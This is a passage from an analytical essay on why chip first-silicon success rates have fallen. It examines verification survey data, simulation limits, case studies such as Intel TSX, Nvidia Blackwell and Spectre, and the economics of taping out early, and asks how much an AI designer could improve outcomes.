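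The exact first-pass success rate makes little difference to what an AI would have to achieve. With the old rate of 30%, the earlier calculation gives about 1.2 serious errors per design instead of three, and an AI would have to prevent 96% of them instead of 98% to succeed 95% of the time. In every survey, at least two-thirds of projects needed a respin.

### How Foster explains the decline

Foster's explanation has become broader over time. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, a 2025 blog post about the 14% figure, he puts much of the emphasis on newcomers. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips have begun to design their own. They hire talented engineers but lack decades of experience with the rare cases that ruin a project, and many underestimate how much verification they need. Some come from software, where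 a company can release a product early and patch it later. That habit is expensive in chip design, where a mask set for a 3-nanometre process costs tens of millions of dollars.

He says the decline is especially pronounced among these companies, but gives no separate success rate for them. He also says experienced chipmakers are under pressure from several sources, including advanced packaging and the difficulty of combining several smaller chips into one product. He ends the post by recommending Siemens' verification tools and training.

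Foster's later account makes the problem look harder than it would if inexperience were the main cause. AI might make up for inexperience fairly easily, because a system that had learned from many chip projects could give a newcomer much of the knowledge that established firms have built up.

In his post on the 2026 results, he says the data doesn't support blaming any single cause, such as a shortage of verification engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure, larger designs or too little automation. He thinks the nature of complexity has changed. Chips now combine many processors with software, security features and safety requirements, and failures increasingly come from how these parts interact. He asks whether what teams must verify has grown faster than what they traditionally count as verification.

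According to Verification Academy, first-silicon success stayed in a fairly stable range for most of the past twenty years because verification methods improved quickly enough to keep up with growing designs. It suggests that the industry may now have entered a "new verification regime", in which verification no longer keeps up.

The long stable period is the best evidence that something has changed, since designs were also getting more complex then. But only two surveys have used the new method, too few to distinguish a lasting change from a bad few years. Foster's explanation fits the results, but so would several others, and he himself says the study doesn't establish that processors, AI accelerators, safety, security or any other single factor lowers the success rate.

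In Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, Brian Bailey blames the drop to 14% on pressure from AI, with companies rushing to produce chips for software that changes faster than hardware can, while their verification tools have not become much more productive. He argues that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the drop, though this argument is weaker for 2026, when the sample contained so many processor and accelerator projects. Replying to a reader below the article, he acknowledges that the survey doesn't identify causes and adds that companies may have been cutting costs during an industry slowdown.

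### Evidence from outside the survey

Independent figures have long been scarce. In *Do Chips Really Work The First Time?* (2014), Bailey complained that most of the available data on respins was ten years old and that new data didn't seem to be coming. Nine years later, Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* still relied on the Wilson survey for its charts, while reporting doubts in the industry that such surveys capture the whole problem.

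Company announcements show what is possible, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Google's first TPU, for example, went to production unchanged, while Raspberry Pi revised the RP2350 after launch. Companies have good reason to publicise first silicon that goes straight to production, and usually gain nothing by disclosing that a chip needed three spins. Even a long list of announced successes would therefore be compatible with a success rate of 5%.

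People at other firms describe the same trend. Matt Graham, who works on verification software at Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people for the extra tape-outs. Ashish Darbari, the head of the verification company Axiomise, said that within the first two or three weeks of a project, his engineers keep finding error cases that the designers missed because they ran out of time. These accounts are useful because both men see many customers' designs. But their companies sell verification products or services, so they share Siemens' commercial interest, and neither gives a success rate of his own.

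The article also reports that some large companies design chips only for their own use and budget for a respin from the start. It notes that this makes the survey's numbers harder to interpret, since a planned respin is not quite a failure.

Mask orders would be a better check than more interviews. Every respin needs at least one new mask, so foundries and mask makers could count respins without relying on anyone's memory. They could also separate full respins from metal-only ones and compare the same kinds of chip from year to year.

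## Why do chips that passed simulation still fail?

A chip can pass simulation and still fail because the design departs from its specification in a case nobody simulated (a design gap), or because the manufactured silicon behaves differently from the model (a model gap). A chip that meets its specification can also fail if the specification omits something that matters in use (a specification gap).

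An AI would need different information to close each of these gaps. The RTL and the specification contain everything needed to find a design gap. Closing a model gap may require measurements that nobody has made yet, and closing a specification gap requires knowing what customers, programmers and attackers will do with the chip.

### What engineers blame for respins

Logic and functional flaws were still a major contributor to respins in 2026, according to Siemens, whose survey participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. The public summaries of the survey give no percentages for these causes, so the latest available figures come from earlier editions. In 2022, logic or functional flaws caused about 50% of failures, according to SemiWiki's account of a talk by Foster. The next four causes that year were, in order, analog circuits, power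 consumption, clocking and yield, according to another SemiWiki article. Foster's report on the 2020 survey includes figures for analog, safety and security.

| Cause of respins | Where it mostly belongs | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or function | design gap | about 50% (2022) |
| Analog circuits | model gap | 41% (2020); second in 2022 |
| Power consumption | model gap, or specification gap if the workload was unexpected | third in 2022 |
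| Clocking | model gap, because RTL simulation leaves some of it out | fourth in 2022 |
| Yield | model gap | fifth in 2022 |
| Timing | model gap | reported in 2026 |
| Firmware | design gap or specification gap | reported in 2026 |
| Safety | specification gap | 11% (2020) |
| Security | specification gap | 10% (2020) |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one respin can have several causes. The sorting is also approximate, because Siemens asks what kind of flaw a chip had but not why the checks missed it, and a security flaw can be an ordinary coding mistake.

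The mix of causes may be changing. In the 2024 results, Clarke found that logic flaws were stable or falling while flaws in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. Two years earlier, Siemens EDA had seen safety and security flaws decline. A change in how participants were recruited could explain the reversal.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much better logic design alone could help. In 2022, 76% of projects needed a respin. If logic flaws contributed to half of those, the other half, 38% of all projects, would have needed one even with perfect logic. An AI that wrote perfect logic and changed nothing else would therefore have raised first-pass success from 24% to at most 62%. The real gain would have been smaller, because some of the chips with logic flaws had other flaws too. If the same split held in 2026, perfect logic would have raised the success rate from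 5% to at most about 53%.

### Why nobody can test every case

Even a simple circuit has too many cases to try them all. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible input pairs. Checking all of them at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years.

Unlike that circuit, most circuits have memory, and what they do next depends on what their registers already hold. Each register bit doubles the number of possible states, so a block with one kilobyte of registers (8,192 bits) has up to about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. The block can't reach many of these, and most of the rest behave alike. Engineers therefore don't need to test them all, but they do have to guess which ones behave differently.

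Simulation is also too slow to cover much of a chip's working life. At 1,000 cycles per second, close to the speed Chen and colleagues measured for a large processor, simulating an hour of a 1 GHz chip's operation would take 114 years. An emulator running a million cycles per second would need 42 days.

Buying more computers has limited benefit. Suppose a company simulates its chip on 10,000 computers for 100 days, at 1,000 cycles per second each. Together they simulate 8.64 × 10¹³ cycles, as many as one finished chip running at 1 GHz completes in a day. Each computer covers less than nine seconds of the chip's operation, so none would reach a fault that takes an hour of continuous running to appear, unless engineers started it from a later point saved from an emulator.

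If a bug appears at random once every *N* cycles on average, the chance of missing it in *k* cycles of testing is

*P*(miss) = e^(−*k*/*N*)

The 10,000 computers would have a 92% chance of missing a bug that appears once in 10¹⁵ cycles. A customer running 1,000 of the finished chips would see that bug about every 17 minutes.

Good engineers do much better than this by aiming their tests at likely trouble, such as a buffer that fills up just as two requests arrive, and they can use formal verification on selected parts. SemiWiki cites an industry rule of thumb that new code contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a design with a million new lines would start with 15,000 to 50,000. If three serious bugs are the only ones left at tape-out, the team has removed at least 99.98%. Most bugs are presumably easy to find, so removing the last three could be far harder than the percentage suggests.

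In the same talk, Foster advised engineers to create fewer bugs in the first place. The rule of thumb of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines seems to hold in any language, so engineers who can replace 1,000 lines of RTL with 100 lines in a higher-level language should expect about two to five bugs. An AI could apply this advice as well as people can, without new knowledge about silicon.

Errors continue to turn up as a design moves towards layout. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026) describes how engineers checked a particle-detector chip for an experiment at CERN. They triplicated its logic, a common protection against radiation, and then converted it to gates. They found 38% of the errors in the original RTL. The rest were in the triplicated RTL, the gate-level netlist or the verification code. Some of the RTL errors appeared only in specific conditions. For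 example, the chip occasionally lost a particle hit when a buffer was at the limit of its capacity. Getting from the first netlist to submission took seven months, with an average of one and a half full-time-equivalent engineers. The team found all these errors before manufacture, so they show what kinds of mistakes designers make but not which ones escape verification.

### Intel's transactional memory

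Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) had a well-known bug that was missed before release. Programs that run on several processor cores often use locks so that only one core can change shared data at a time. Locks waste time when the cores would have used different data anyway. *Intel Disables TSX Instructions* (Cutress, 2014) explains how TSX avoids this wait. The programmer marks the start and end of a stretch of code, and the processor runs it without waiting for the lock. If another core interferes with the same data, the processor discards the work and runs the code again with the lock.

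For TSX to work correctly, the processor has to notice every conflict, whatever the other cores are doing, and undo the work completely. Intel had sold its Haswell processors for about a year when it announced, in August 2014, that TSX could make them behave unpredictably. In its list of known faults, Intel blamed a "complex set of internal timing conditions and system events", as the blogger aurel32 quoted in *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?*. Intel disabled the feature by updating the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions stored inside it.

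According to TechRadar's *Intel's Haswell processors hit by TSX bug*, someone outside Intel seems to have found the fault before the company confirmed it. A text reposted on the TechPowerUp forum traces the discovery to a diploma thesis at the National Technical University of Athens. If so, a student project found a fault that Intel's simulations, its lab tests and a year of customer use had missed.

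Intel's description leaves the exact cause unclear, and "timing conditions" could refer to an electrical problem. But the fault affected both Haswell and early Broadwell processors, which Intel made on different manufacturing processes, with 22-nanometre and 14-nanometre transistors. An electrical fault would probably not have appeared on both, whereas a logic error would have been copied along with the design. According to the TechPowerUp text, Intel fixed the fault in a new version of Broadwell in November 2014.

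If the TSX fault in Haswell was a logic error, it could have been found in the RTL before the first chip was made. A designer could have found it by reasoning through every way the cores might interfere with each other, but that is very difficult. The same text describes another TSX fault, involving the order of memory operations in Intel's later Skylake processors, which Intel disclosed in 2018.

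### When silicon differs from the model

Analog circuits are especially vulnerable to gaps in simulation models because they depend on exact voltages. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that the share of respins involving analog flaws nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020. Foster suspected this was a fluke, but it happened again in 2022.

Siemens EDA's 2022 data doesn't fit well with the idea that chips fail because engineers don't yet have good models of the newest transistors. Processes of 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16% of the cases, and the problem appeared on almost all processes, including very old ones of 150 nanometres and larger. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates had respins due to analog flaws. Many of those designs may have been small sensor chips.

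Foster thinks the main problem is that companies are putting more analog circuits on digital chips before they have mature methods for designing the two together. If so, engineers could prevent many analog respins by using existing transistor models more carefully. But the survey didn't cover the root causes of analog flaws, so we can't tell from it how many respins were due to bad models and how many to bad design.

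Simulation can leave out problems that engineers understand well, such as those caused by clocking. According to SemiWiki, 93% of chip designs in 2022 had parts running on clocks that weren't synchronised with each other. When a signal crosses between such parts, it can change just as a register samples it. The register may then hover between 0 and 1 before settling on either value, which engineers call metastability. In an RTL simulation, every register always takes a clean 0 or 1. Some metastability bugs therefore can't appear there, according to Foster's 2020 report, and they are also hard to reproduce in the laboratory.

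Engineers can still calculate the risk. A standard formula for the average time between failures is

*MTBF* = e^(*t*/*τ*) ÷ (*T*(window) × *f*(clock) × *f*(data))

where *t* is the time the register has to settle, *τ* describes how quickly it settles, *T*(window) is the short period in which a change causes trouble, and the two frequencies are how often the register samples and how often the signal changes. Suppose *τ* is 10 picoseconds, the window is 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz and the signal changes 100 million times per second. If the register has 200 picoseconds to settle, it will fail about every four minutes. With 500 picoseconds, it will fail about once in 80 million years.

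The usual remedy is to add a second register, which gives the signal time to settle. Checking tools can search the RTL for crossings that lack this protection, without running a simulation. An AI could avoid most of these failures using knowledge that engineers already have. It would need measurements only if it didn't know *τ* for the chip's registers, for instance on a new process.

Some differences between simulation and hardware come from the software that translates the design into a circuit. *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System with a Silicon-Validated Spiking State-of-Charge Core* (2026) describes a small neural network, built on an FPGA, that estimates the charge left in an electric aircraft's battery. The design matched the reference results bit for bit in an RTL simulation and in two simulations of the implemented circuit, one of which included timing, but it gave wrong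 results on the FPGA itself. One rebuilt version always went wrong at step 187, and another went wrong from the start.

Random electrical faults don't usually repeat so exactly. The engineers concluded that the logic was sound but that the synthesis software was mishandling one way of writing it. By comparing internal values, they traced the fault to certain running totals that had reached about 100 million, roughly a hundred times more than correct addition could produce. Engineers can fix such a fault by rewriting the code, without any new physics. But since all three simulations passed, only someone who already distrusted that way of writing the code could have predicted the failure.

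Values that designers leave undefined cause a related problem. A simulator gives such a signal the value X, for unknown, but a real wire can only carry a 0 or a 1. Ashish Darbari of Axiomise told Semiconductor Engineering that leaving values undefined to save power can make a block vulnerable to malicious circuitry. An AI could easily find these signals because they are visible in the design.

### Nvidia's Blackwell

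Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor that joins two very large chips in one package, had a flaw that checking its logic would not have found. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield and had set money aside to cover low-yielding material. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the change didn't affect how the processor functioned. In October, he called the problem a design flaw and said Nvidia was entirely to blame.

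Nvidia didn't explain the flaw in its announcements. Industry analysts attributed it to the package, where the chips, the bridges that connect them and the board underneath expand by different amounts as they heat up. This could warp the assembly and break connections.

If the analysts are right, Nvidia had part of the information it needed. Engineers can look up how much each material expands and calculate how a package should bend. But yield depends on how thousands of packages vary when a factory assembles them by a fairly new method, and that is much harder to calculate. Huang's acceptance of blame suggests Nvidia thought it could have avoided the flaw, but he didn't say whether more careful calculation would have been enough.

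It might have helped to run a cheaper experiment before tape-out, measuring how dummy packages made from the same materials, but without working processors, warped. An AI would still have to build and test these packages, but it could do so while designing the processor. Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that a good thinker can find faster tests would fit this case better than the claim that an AI could do without tests.

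### What the specification leaves out

Some of the flaws that Siemens counts as functional start in the specification. In its 2022 results, design errors were the leading root cause of functional flaws, but participants also blamed specifications that were incorrect, incomplete or changed during the project. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys put much more weight on changes, telling Semiconductor Engineering that the 2024 survey showed 70% of respins were "design errors due to changes in the spec". He may have combined two of the survey's categories, since Siemens lists design errors and changes to the specification separately. He also said that somebody had misunderstood the specification, which is a different problem from the specification changing.

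These problems need different remedies. An AI that reads carefully might never misunderstand a specification, and it might notice when two requirements conflict. It can't know that a customer will ask for something else six months later, but it could finish the design sooner, which would leave less time for the requirements to change.

Other omissions concern how parts of the chip designed by different teams interact. Each part can pass its own tests while relying on something that another part doesn't guarantee. For example, a power-management block might switch off a memory that the start-up firmware expects to find running. Verification Academy says that such interactions may be "never stated explicitly until bring-up exposes them". Simulation can't flag a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down. But both designs exist before manufacture, so an AI that understood the whole chip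 could find many of these conflicts by reasoning from them.

The problem is harder to solve for AI accelerators. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that their complex workloads introduce behaviour that engineers don't know how to describe precisely, which makes it very hard to verify. A chip with no bugs can also turn out to be too slow if researchers invent a new kind of neural network after tape-out, and no measurement of silicon would have warned the designers about that.

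### Spectre

Spectre, a security flaw that researchers at Google and elsewhere made public in January 2018, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm that were working as specified. To save time, modern processors predict the result of a check, such as whether a position lies inside a list, and continue running the program before the result is available. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results of that extra work. The official specification defines what programs should find in the processor's registers and memory afterwards, and the discarded work doesn't change those contents.

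But the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can tell what is there by timing how long it takes to read. In one version of the attack, the attacker supplies many valid positions, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then supplies one beyond the end of the list. The processor reads the secret byte there and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to load, then detects the mistake and discards the result. The attacker times all 256 places, and the one that loads quickly reveals the secret byte.

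Designers had all the necessary facts years before many of the affected chips were made. They had built the guessing and the caches, and by 2005 researchers had published attacks that stole encryption keys by timing a cache. A complete proof that the processor met its specification would not have helped, because the specification didn't cover timing. No one had asked whether discarded work could leak secrets. Of these examples, this one probably best supports the expectation that an AI could get more out of existing knowledge.

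People kept finding related flaws after Spectre. Almost two years later, Intel (2019) disclosed one in TSX. When a processor abandoned a TSX transaction, an attacker could sometimes read data left in the processor's internal buffers. The flaw exposed the same buffers as an earlier attack, but through a new mechanism. Human experts had missed it even though they knew what kind of flaw to look for. An AI would have to search for the whole class of flaws, not just the known examples.

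Neither Spectre nor the TSX bug would lower a first-pass success rate, because both were discovered after the affected processors were on sale. An AI could get every chip into production on the first spin and still leave flaws like these in them.

### Which failures could better reasoning remove?

| Failure | Could designers have known enough before manufacture? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
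| TSX bug | very probably | reasoning through rare interactions between cores |
| Battery-monitor FPGA | partly | knowing how the synthesis software behaves, or an earlier trial |
| Blackwell's low yield | partly | calculating the stresses and measuring sample packages |
| Spectre | yes | asking whether discarded work leaves traces |

The table suggests that better reasoning could remove most failures in ordinary digital logic, clocking and the way parts of a chip fit together, because those circuits are fully described on a computer. Reasoning would help less with analog circuits and yield on a new manufacturing or packaging process, since the necessary data may not exist. It would also help less with requirements that depend on what people decide later.

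Not every new chip needs new measurements. On an established process, an AI could rely on the foundry's existing measurements, and a company could measure a package once and use it for several products. But the fastest AI chips are often among the first to use new processes.

How much time better reasoning would save also depends on how long each kind of failure delays the chip. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) expresses this as

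*E*[*T*(delivery)] = *E*[*T*(first pass)] + Σ *P*(*k*) × *D*(*k*)

where *P*(*k*) is the probability of a particular kind of respin and *D*(*k*) is the extra delay it causes on average. Delays that overlap count only once. Suppose logic flaws have a 40% chance of causing a four-month delay, and packaging flaws have a 10% chance of causing a separate delay of twelve months. Logic flaws then add 1.6 months on average and packaging flaws add 1.2, even though logic flaws are four times as common. An AI that prevented every logic flaw would still leave over 40% of the expected delay.

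The formula also shows when extra checking is worthwhile. In the same example, a check that took two weeks but halved the risk of a logic respin would save about 0.8 months on average, a net gain of more than a week. *Between Spark and Silicon* doesn't claim that current AI agents reduce respins. It proposes that researchers test whether they do by tracking respins, escaped bugs and factory time separately.

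## Do low success rates show a limit of simulation or a choice by design teams?

A chip can fail because simulation couldn't have revealed its faults, or because the team stopped looking for them. No team can check a large design completely, so each has to decide when to stop. Bryan Dickman and Joe Convey, writing on SemiWiki, describe verification as a search with limited resources that ends when the remaining risk seems acceptable. Neil Hand of Siemens EDA similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Done?* that a team can never be done, and can only ask whether it has reached its risk tolerance. If so, a 5% success rate may result more from teams accepting risk to avoid delay than from the limits of simulation.

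### When more checking stops paying for itself

Suppose a team could check its design for *k* more months before tape-out. The extra time is worth it if

*c* × *k* < (*P*(now) − *P*(later)) × (*M* + *c* × *D*)

where *c* is the cost of a month's delay, *P*(now) and *P*(later) are the chances of needing a respin without and with the extra checking, *M* is the price of new masks, and *D* is the number of months a respin adds.

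Delay can easily cost more than masks. At a 2014 conference panel covered in Tech Design Forum's *Early tape-out*, Eric Rentschler of Mentor Graphics described products that bring in $3 million to $6 million a day. The panel put masks for a 14- or 16-nanometre process at $5 million to $6 million, or one to two days of such revenue. If *M* is small enough to ignore, *c* cancels out and the rule becomes *k* ÷ *D* < *P*(now) − *P*(later). With a three-month respin, an extra month of checking must then cut the risk by more than 33 percentage points to be worthwhile, however valuable the product is.

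Rizzatti (2011), in *Missing Your Schedule Can Cost You Plenty*, estimates the cost of delay with a simple model. Sales rise in a straight line to a peak halfway through the product's life, then fall in a straight line to zero. A late product has less time to climb before the market starts to shrink. If the peak comes *W* months after the planned launch and the product is *d* months late, the share of revenue lost is

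*d* × (3*W* − *d*) ÷ 2*W*²

For a product with a 24-month life (*W* = 12), a two-month delay loses 23.6% of expected sales. If those sales are $500 million, the loss is $118 million, compared with $3 million for the masks in Rizzatti's example. Rizzatti, who worked for a company that sold emulators, used these figures to argue for avoiding respins. But the loss is the same if the team spends those two months on extra checking.

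In this illustrative example, a design has three serious errors on average, and each extra month of checking halves that number. A respin adds four months, requires $20 million of new masks and fixes every error. As before, the chance of first-pass success with an average of *m* serious errors is e⁻ᵐ. The last two columns give the combined expected cost of the extra checking and a possible respin.

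| Extra months of checking | Serious errors left | First-pass success | Expected cost if a month's delay costs $25m | Expected cost if a month's delay costs $35m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5% | $114.0m | $152.0m |
| 1 | 1.5 | 22% | $118.2m | $159.3m |
| 2 | 0.75 | 47% | $113.3m | $154.4m |
| 3 | 0.375 | 69% | $112.5m | $155.0m |
| 4 | 0.19 | 83% | $120.5m | $167.4m |

Suppose two companies have the same design and the same simulators. The one that loses $25 million a month should check for three more months and expect a 69% success rate, while the one that loses $35 million a month should tape out immediately and expect a 5% success rate. Checking for just one more month is a poor choice for both, because a chip with an average of 1.5 serious errors will probably still need a respin.

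The example makes early tape-out look better than it is, because it assumes that engineers can find every remaining error on the first chips. At the 2014 panel, Kevin Reick of IBM described a bug that forced engineers to switch off a processor's data cache, so they couldn't find other bugs behind it. If the first chip doesn't start, the company may lose three months and learn very little.

### Teams that plan to find bugs on the finished chip

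Some companies treat first silicon as a faster way to find bugs. Sharad Kumar of the chipmaker Freescale told the panel that several recent projects had needed respins, and proposed taping out the next generation earlier to avoid a third version. When a Freescale chip needed a second respin, the cause was usually a functional error, which engineers could in principle have found in the RTL.

According to Bentley, in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, the first silicon of the Pentium 4 only had to work well enough to start operating systems and run applications, so that engineers could find the remaining problems in the laboratory. Intel taped out in December 1999 and qualified the processor for production ten months later, a company record for a new design of this kind. Before tape-out, the team logged 7,855 logic bugs. It also tracked about 250,000 conditions involving more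 than one unit of the processor, roughly a quarter of which had not occurred in simulation by then.

Intel might have preferred to test the rest, but its simulations of the whole chip ran at only 3 to 5 clock ticks per second on the better computers. All its simulations together came to 238 billion ticks, about four minutes of a 1 GHz chip's operation. Such slow simulation made further checking expensive, so it was sensible to stop. A technical limit can therefore lead to a low success rate by making it reasonable for a design team to stop checking.

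The case for early tape-out gets stronger as post-silicon debugging improves, because a company that can debug silicon quickly has less reason to insist on a perfect first version. *Post-Silicon Validation of the IBM POWER9 Processor*, by Kolan, Mendelson and colleagues, reports that IBM found and handled 30% more logic bugs on that chip than on its predecessor in 80% of the time, or about 1.6 times as many bugs per week.

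*Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) compared similar projects that used either reprogrammable or custom chips. The custom-chip teams needed 2.2 times as many person-months as the teams with reprogrammable chips, which built many prototypes. Thomke attributed over 43% of the difference to how the teams experimented. Designers should switch from simulation to prototypes when prototypes become the more efficient way to find errors. But some switched too early because their allotted simulation time had run out, according to INFORMS's *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998). Those designers had not reached the limit of simulation or worked out the best time to stop.

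### Better tools can lead to harder chips

If companies choose how much risk to take, better tools need not raise the success rate. Let *n* be the number of new features in a chip and *q* the average number of serious errors left in each, so that the chip has an average of *m* = *n* × *q* serious errors. A chip with 12 new features and 0.1 errors per feature has a success rate of e^(−1.2), or about 30%. If a better tool halves *q*, the company could build the same chip and succeed about 55% of the time, or build one with 24 new features and still succeed about 30% of the time. The second option may look safer for the business if a competitor is about to release a faster chip.

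This would explain why first-silicon success stayed near 30% for years. Siemens EDA pointed out in 2014 that the number of spins wasn't rising even though designs had become more complex. Its later paper *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* says that large investments in verification tools and hiring hadn't improved the success rate. If simulation hadn't improved, the rate should have fallen as designs grew. The tools clearly did improve, and companies seem to have used the improvement to build more ambitious chips. But a stable rate doesn't prove they had found the best balance, since tools and designs could also have advanced at similar speeds by chance.

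### Do teams that try harder succeed more often?

Siemens' *Conclusion* to its 2014 survey reports that first silicon succeeded for 34% of designs with more than 80 million gates but only 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the size of modern designs is not the main obstacle. Teams on small designs used fewer of the standard verification methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer. Siemens' *Conclusion* to its 2016 survey reports the same pattern by size, and also that projects using more of these methods succeeded more often.

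These results suggest that many teams could have prevented more failures with methods they already knew. The trade-off may also explain why they didn't, because small chips often use older processes with cheaper masks. But small chips also have more trouble with analog circuits, and many large ones consist mostly of existing blocks that have already been tested. Siemens calls lower verification effort only one possible factor. If large designs still do better, the survey's bias towards large teams would make the 5% figure for 2026 too high.

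FPGA engineers use simulators similar to those chip designers use, but they can correct a mistake without new masks. In 2016, 22% of FPGA projects reached production without a significant bug, while 33% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success. Hand says FPGA teams take more risks because they can fix problems afterwards. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

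According to Semiconductor Engineering, 75% of projects in the 2024 survey finished late, up from about two-thirds. A team that is already late has a strong reason to stop checking. But a respin can also make a project late, so we can't tell from this figure how many teams cut their checks short. The figure does show that many companies will miss a deadline if they have to.

Companies new to chip design, which Foster partly blames for the decline, may misjudge the risk. In his view, verification should take 60–70% of the engineering effort on a chip project, but many newcomers see it as overhead. In the formula, such a company stops verifying early because its estimate of *P*(now) is too low, so its failures reflect neither a limit of simulation nor a sensible decision to accept the risk.

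Safety-critical projects fit the trade-off less well. Siemens found in 2016 that they succeeded no more often than other projects, even though an undetected fault in a car or a medical device can be extremely expensive, which should lead teams to check for longer. One reason is that safety features add complexity. A backup circuit needs its own logic to detect a fault and take over, and engineers must check that logic too. Safety-critical teams may also order a respin for a fault that a toy maker would leave in the product. That could explain the extra spins, but safety-critical FPGA projects were also no better at keeping bugs out of production.

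### How designers buy certainty with performance

Google's first TPU, which went to production unchanged, had little time in its schedule for a respin. Google designed, verified, built and installed it in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The engineers made it a card that plugs into an existing server to reduce the risk of delay. They had the server send instructions to the chip, instead of having the chip fetch them, to make the hardware easier to debug. They also left out circuits that would have saved work by skipping zeros.

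With a longer schedule, Jouppi and colleagues could have connected the TPU to faster memory. They later estimated that this would have made it 2.6 times as fast on average across six applications, or 1.9 times as fast including the time spent communicating with the server. Even without the faster memory, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times faster than the processors Google could otherwise have used. A team with such a large advantage can give up a factor of two and still be far ahead, but the same loss would leave a team trying to beat an established AI chip by 50% with a chip slower than its competitor.

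Designers can make such a trade by widening the timing margin. At a lower clock speed, signals have more time to arrive, so the chip can tolerate slower transistors than the model predicted. Google's engineers thought that more aggressive design could have raised the TPU's clock speed from 700 to 1,050 MHz. But memory was usually the bottleneck, so the faster clock would have made almost no difference on average. Speed matters more in other designs. In *When Developing New Silicon IP, Is First Pass Success Possible?* (2015), Freescale engineer Brandt Braswell describes two to three spins or more as typical for reaching the targeted performance. With a lower target, some of those first versions might have been good enough.

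Designers can also reuse blocks that already work. For its second TPU, Google planned not to "invent anything more than necessary", according to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*. The team began with a well-understood type of processor and added matrix operations. Designers still have to check how old and new blocks interact, and an old block may be slower than one built for the purpose.

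Redundancy protects against manufacturing defects but not against logic errors in the design, which every copy of a unit shares. Suppose a chip has ten identical processing units, each with a 95% chance of being free of manufacturing defects. All ten will work on only 60% of chips, but at least eight will work on 99%. If the maker sells the chip as an eight-unit product, it gives up a fifth of the performance but can use nearly every chip.

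Features that firmware can change or switch off help with logic errors. Kumar said that Freescale put extra logic on its chips so engineers could work around faults. A function that runs in firmware is usually slower than one built into the circuit, but engineers can correct it without new masks. Google made a related choice with its later TPUs. Jouppi told Google Cloud that the company gave up the last 10–20% of optimisation to keep them flexible, because nobody knew what AI models would look like in two to eight years.

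Spare gates, by contrast, take up area and make a metal-only respin possible, but they don't make the first version more likely to succeed. Because they shorten *D* and lower *M*, they may even lead a company to tape out sooner. First-pass success rates can therefore fall while development gets faster.

### What could an AI aiming for first-pass success achieve?

An AI could raise the success rate a lot just by checking designs faster. Suppose that in the earlier example it halved the number of serious errors every quarter of a month instead of every month. The company that loses $35 million a month would then minimize its expected cost by checking for about five weeks. Its success rate would rise from 5% to 91%, and its expected cost would fall from $152 million to $58 million. This assumes that the checks can find every kind of error. If the original three errors included an average of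 0.6 physical faults that no check would catch, the success rate could never exceed e^(−0.6), or about 55%.

The AI could partly overcome that limit by designing a slower chip on a well-measured process, with wide margins and few new features. An AI that needed a working device and had only one chance to build it would probably do this. An AI company competing to make the fastest chip might instead use the same abilities to attempt designs that people would consider too risky, as chipmakers seem to have done with earlier tools. Its success rate could then stay low even with superhuman designers.

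### What the trade-off cannot explain

The fall to 5% is hard to explain by design teams' choices alone. In the worked example, a modest rise in the cost of delay can make the best success rate to aim for fall sharply, and the race to build AI chips has plausibly made delay more expensive. But companies have different costs, so they wouldn't all reach that point within a few years. Mask prices have also risen, which gives companies a reason to spend longer checking their designs. Some of the decline since 2020 may instead come from the change in how Siemens found participants.

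Some teams also fail after doing all the checking they had planned. Hagai Arbel, who runs the verification company Vtool, told Semiconductor Engineering that quite a few chips with bugs bad enough for a respin had reached 100% coverage, the usual standard for being done. This means that tests have run every line of the code and reached every situation on the team's list. If the list omits a situation, running the same tests for another month won't help much. These teams needed better ideas about what to test, which an AI might have, and they hadn't knowingly accepted the risk.

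According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, functional and clocking flaws became less common as causes of respins between 2012 and 2018, but first-silicon success still fell slightly. The decline came from problems such as signals arriving too early or too late, supply voltage dropping across the chip, and faults where analog and digital circuits meet. More logic simulation wouldn't have caught most of these. But teams can calculate timing and voltage before tape-out, so they may have stopped those checks too early as well.

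The larger difficulty is that almost any success rate can look like a sensible choice afterwards, because outsiders rarely know what delay costs a company. We can roughly test one of the formula's predictions, that teams should check more and succeed more often when respins take longer. Rentschler said in 2014 that a respin took two or three months, up from a little over one month ten years earlier, but first-silicon success stayed near 30% in the surveys of that period. Growing designs could have cancelled out the extra checking, but the flat success rate still counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

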